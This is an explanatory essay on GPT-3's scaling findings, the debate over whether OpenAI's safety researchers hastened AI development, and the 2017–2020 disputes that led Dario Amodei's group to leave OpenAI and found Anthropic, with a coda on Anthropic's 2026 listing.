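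The main finding was that GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt. A user might give it several English sentences with French translations, then a new English sentence, and the model would continue with the French. Its parameters did not change, so it did not need retraining for each task. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which beat models trained specially for question answering. On another set, Natural Questions, it reached only 29.9% with several examples, against 36.6% for a specially trained model. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones.

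A bug in the filter had let some test questions into the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the leak made little difference to most scores, and left out or marked the results they doubted. The loss stayed close to the power law as computing power increased another hundredfold. This surprised many people who had expected the benefits of size to run out, including the writer Gwern, who described the surprise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

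GPT-3 was much too large for its data by DeepMind's later rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, since it had fewer than two. With the same computing power, OpenAI could have reached that ratio by training a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

According to the list of contributions, Amodei "designed and led the research". Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to plan its size and data. Radford had first shown that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, and Sutskever had been an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model.

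Five of the scaling paper's ten authors left for Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei. All five also worked on GPT-3, as did Mann, Askell and Clark, so at least eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors left. Those who left were a minority, but they included each paper's first two authors and three of the four people who ran GPT-3's main training experiments. Radford and Sutskever stayed at OpenAI.

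### Did the safety researchers speed up the race?

Some people concerned about AI safety think this group did more to hasten dangerous AI than to prevent it. One critic calls its members moderate accelerationists. On this view, the team trained models at a scale that no other laboratory was ready to pay for, then showed competitors how to do the same by publishing papers. Withholding the models did little to help, because a paper or a demonstration was enough to get others to start similar work.

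The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to gain a lead over less careful competitors and time to make the model safe.

Members of the group have given several reasons for scaling. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation published by Anthropic, the company's founders recall that earlier models "weren't smart enough" for human feedback training, and that the safety team worked on scaling partly because good forecasts of AI progress would make others take safety seriously. Kaplan told the US Senate that safety research on the most advanced systems is necessary. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group had believed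 more strongly than most of OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling alone was not enough. The group also expected other companies to build such models anyway.

Christiano also applied his argument about abrupt progress to AI research as a whole. He reasoned that chips would have kept improving during any delay, which could have led to a sudden jump once research caught up. He guessed that avoiding such a jump was worth more than the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more.

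The human feedback experiments only partly support the first of these reasons. They succeeded with models of 774 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is a good argument for GPT-2 but a much weaker one for a model over a hundred times its size. Amodei did have a more ambitious goal. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values.

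The dates give some support to the claim that others would have scaled anyway. NVIDIA reached 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google reached 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020, all before GPT-3. Other researchers had also published power laws for neural networks as early as 2017. But all three models came after GPT-2, and GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest.

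Google's slow response to GPT-3 counts against the claim. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, responded to GPT-3 by proposing that Google pool its computing power to train one giant model, but that its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. DeepMind reacted sooner and put more resources into language models after GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a former member of the safety team, had already brought DeepMind a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling them.

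It is hard to attribute all of this to the people who left, because Radford built GPT-1 before the safety team took up language models, and Sutskever also wanted to scale them up. OpenAI would probably have continued without Amodei's group, but more slowly, since the group planned GPT-3 and did much of the engineering. The critic who calls the group accelerationists guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but that estimate covers the whole company, including Altman's fundraising and the work of everyone who stayed.

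## Why and how the group left

Dario Amodei and several others who had built GPT-3 resigned from OpenAI seven months after the company introduced it. They had spent three years quarrelling with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman over money, credit and control of the technology.

Most of the detail comes from three long articles published in 2026. Hagey and Jin's report in the *Wall Street Journal* relies on interviews with people at both companies, most of them unnamed. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's article in the *New Yorker* uses notes Amodei had kept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who considers Altman untrustworthy, quotes it at length in *OpenAI #16*. Kevin Roose's article in the *Atlantic* came out of work on his book *The AGI Chronicles*, for which he interviewed more than 150 people. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) retell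 the article in Chinese.

### The countries plan

In 2017 Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI, and the laboratory needed money. That autumn a policy adviser hired by Amodei suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate on advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw a chance to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, because he wanted to avoid destabilising the world order.

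Five people described the plan to Roose as an auction of rights to OpenAI's future AGI. In 龙's retelling, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take such a technology from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money. Jack Clark told the *New Yorker* that Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would feel it had to pay for fear of being left behind if its rivals did, even if all of them would be safer if nobody paid.

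Amodei thought a plan to sell AGI to rival powers was close to treason, and he considered quitting. In December 2017 he wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would intensify an arms race, might contribute to human rights abuses, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

OpenAI told the *Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious. The *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes suggest otherwise, citing documents from the time and reporting that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. The *New Yorker* reports that OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, while 龙 attributes its end to the arrival of Microsoft, which did not invest until 2019.

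### Altman's promises and Brockman's exclusion

Musk had also asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if neither of them was in charge, and Altman promised that neither would be, according to Hagey and Jin.

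Amodei soon learned from Brockman that Altman had made another promise, to let Brockman and Sutskever remove him as chief executive if they thought he was doing a bad job. All three parties to this pact confirmed it to the *New Yorker*. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had offered it unprompted, over their objections. Altman disputed that he had offered it in exchange for the title of chief executive, which he said he took only because others asked him to. The two promises did not strictly contradict each other, but the power to dismiss the chief executive would give Brockman and Sutskever considerable influence over the laboratory, whoever ran it from day to day.

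The next fight was about the language models. Brockman wanted to work on them, and Dario Amodei, by then research director, wanted to keep him off the project. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting Dario Amodei listed his objections, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified that executives were fighting over his preferences. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

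Hagey and Jin report no safety reason for keeping Brockman out, and several of Amodei's other grievances were about recognition. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had. When Altman agreed to make Amodei vice president in 2019, the email to the board also recorded Amodei's agreement to stop disparaging projects he didn't believe in.

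### Microsoft and the merge-and-assist clause

In the merge-and-assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The clause is meant to avoid a final race in which nobody has time for precautions.

In 2019 OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger. A merger or sale was the most likely way for OpenAI to join another project, so the promise now seemed to depend on Microsoft's consent. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the *New Yorker*. He says that Altman denied the provision existed, even though Amodei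 read it aloud to him, and that a colleague then had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this, according to the passage in thezvi.

In Roose's slightly different version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the protection he wanted, and Amodei concluded that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied. Both versions could be true of different conversations. The contract would show what power Microsoft received, but the claim that Altman lied about it rests largely on Amodei's word. Amodei's figure of 80% is also a judgement, because a veto over mergers would still have left OpenAI free to halt its own work or share its research.

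Before training of GPT-3 began, the safety team's members worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment by months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information.

OpenAI was also creating a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that would limit what investors could earn. Holden Karnofsky, a board member, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, so he was not a neutral witness to the wider quarrel.

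### Accusations and access to GPT-3

A few months after Amodei's promotion, Altman called him and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from a senior executive, so Daniela brought in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

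This is Hagey and Jin's account. The *New Yorker* tells almost the same story from Amodei's notes, in which Altman accuses the siblings of plotting a coup. Altman told the magazine that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused them only of "political behavior". Both articles' accounts may have come from the Amodeis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another, hoping to ease the tension. Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had seen the review in advance and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

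That year OpenAI also began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. During the private trial, Amodei asked Altman which customers had approval, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman also proposed giving early access to the rapper Kanye West, who had just posted a video that seemed to show him urinating on a Grammy award, but Clark stopped it. The source includes no reply from Altman on either matter.

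Colleagues also complained about Amodei's circle, which used private Slack channels and safety jargon that outsiders could not follow. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right, so that "because of safety" became a quick way to win any argument. Z Finance adds that Amodei made much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged open sharing. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. This secrecy was consistent with a fear that dangerous knowledge would spread, but it also made the group look like a separate organisation within OpenAI.

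### The terms of the split

In 2019, well before GPT-3, Amodei considered leaving for DeepMind, but Jared Kaplan suggested that he take the safety-minded people and start a company. In 2020 seven of them set up a secret Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if talks fail.

In Roose's account, Amodei's conditions for staying included letting the safety team veto new product releases. He expected a refusal, but hoped the demand would push Altman towards a compromise. Hagey and Jin report that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei told him that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. These may all have been part of the same set of demands. Two of them would have reduced Altman's authority, since a veto would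 have limited what he could sell and Amodei would no longer have answered to him if he reported to the board.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo on two kinds of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI, and he put OpenAI in this category. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

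Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, which the group called "the divorce". 龙 lists the reported terms:

- The leavers had a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted, and then could not hire from the company for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents.
- Both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

At an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, Altman gave a research update and then handed over to Amodei, who announced that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. Staff expressed shock in the chat and asked who would train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all" before OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting. OpenAI also closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. Hours later they held their first meeting as a new company. They wanted to call it Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher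 Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control one. Somebody already owned the web address, so they chose Anthropic.

OpenAI's public announcement on 29 December was much warmer. Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship for years to come, and the company quoted Amodei thanking Altman at the staff meeting. It expected the new project to "probably focus less on product development and more on research". If the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other, this friendliness is weak evidence of how they felt. The management change in the same announcement is more informative, because it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships and made AI safety part of her job. Amodei had wanted a safety team that could stop a product, but OpenAI made one executive responsible for both safety and products.

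### Who left, and when

*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum discussion from the time, pieced together the other departures from Twitter announcements, LinkedIn profiles and a report by Gwern.

| When | Who | Next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Anthropic, as founders |
| Around the turn of the year | Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | Anthropic |
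| Around the turn of the year | Jacob Jackson | His own project, same.energy |
| January 2021 | Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic |
| Early 2021 | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, which he founded |
| February 2021 | Amanda Askell | Anthropic |

Anthropic is usually said to have seven founders. They are listed in the first row of the table, and all seven appear in the company's recorded conversation about its origins. By that count, Mann is a very early employee, though interviewers often introduce him as a co-founder.

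### Safety, distrust, power and money

Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. An earlier press report, copied into Matuschak's notes (*Anthropic AI*), cites two people who attributed the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. 量子位 reports that some people at OpenAI believe the Amodeis wanted power and were good at presenting their ambition as concern for safety.

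OpenAI's turn to business explains little of the departure by itself. Amodei disliked it, but his own ideal company was a quarter commercial, and Anthropic went on to sell AI on a very large scale. He objected most strongly when a deal threatened a commitment, as the merger veto did.

Power and credit clearly mattered. The Obama meeting and the podcast had nothing to do with safety, and The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds both a constant feeling of being overlooked and plenty of evidence for the safety explanation in Hagey's reporting. The demands for a veto and a line to the board are harder to interpret, because an ambitious executive would make them, and so would one who feared for safety and no longer believed the chief executive's assurances. But Amodei wrote his email against the countries plan in 2017, before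 the quarrels over credit that the articles describe, so the safety argument was probably not just a cover for those quarrels.

The evidence for distrust is the strongest. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and Sutskever later reached a similar view, although the two were never close and Amodei had insisted in 2018 that Sutskever should not be in charge. As a board member in 2023, Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages to argue that Altman and Brockman should not run the company. The board then fired Altman, who soon returned. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity. Farrow and Marantz write more cautiously that neither man's documents contain a smoking gun. Sutskever's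 conclusion makes a general pattern more credible but does not confirm Amodei's account of any one conversation.

Amodei's distrust and his concern for safety were closely connected, because he thought whoever ran OpenAI might one day control AGI. The reported disputes were about who would hold that control and under what conditions, and hardly at all about technical safety research. This may partly explain why, by Jacob Hilton's count, nobody from Christiano's alignment group had gone to Anthropic.

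### What followed

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, joined OpenAI around the time of the split to lead alignment. In 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of a new "superalignment" team, to which OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it received between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic, according to passages in thezvi. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

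Amodei's founding plan for Anthropic described a research laboratory of about 50 people, and he estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. The company had about 160 employees in the summer of 2023 and now has more than 5,000. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its value at the end of that day was $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026), but $1.76 trillion according to Nolan, who adds that it has since slipped closer to $1 trillion.

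On the day of the listing, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters for a ban on using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful ones. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, warning that continuing to develop advanced AI was reckless. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was relaying other people's opinions, but they come from the field that supplied most of Anthropic's first employees. According to 龙, Daniela Amodei has voiced a milder version of this worry, asking whether the company might accidentally make things worse.

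Anthropic justifies continuing by saying it can start a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success forces its rivals to compete on safety. For this to work, Anthropic must keep building models good enough to win customers, and competitors must copy its precautions as well as its products.
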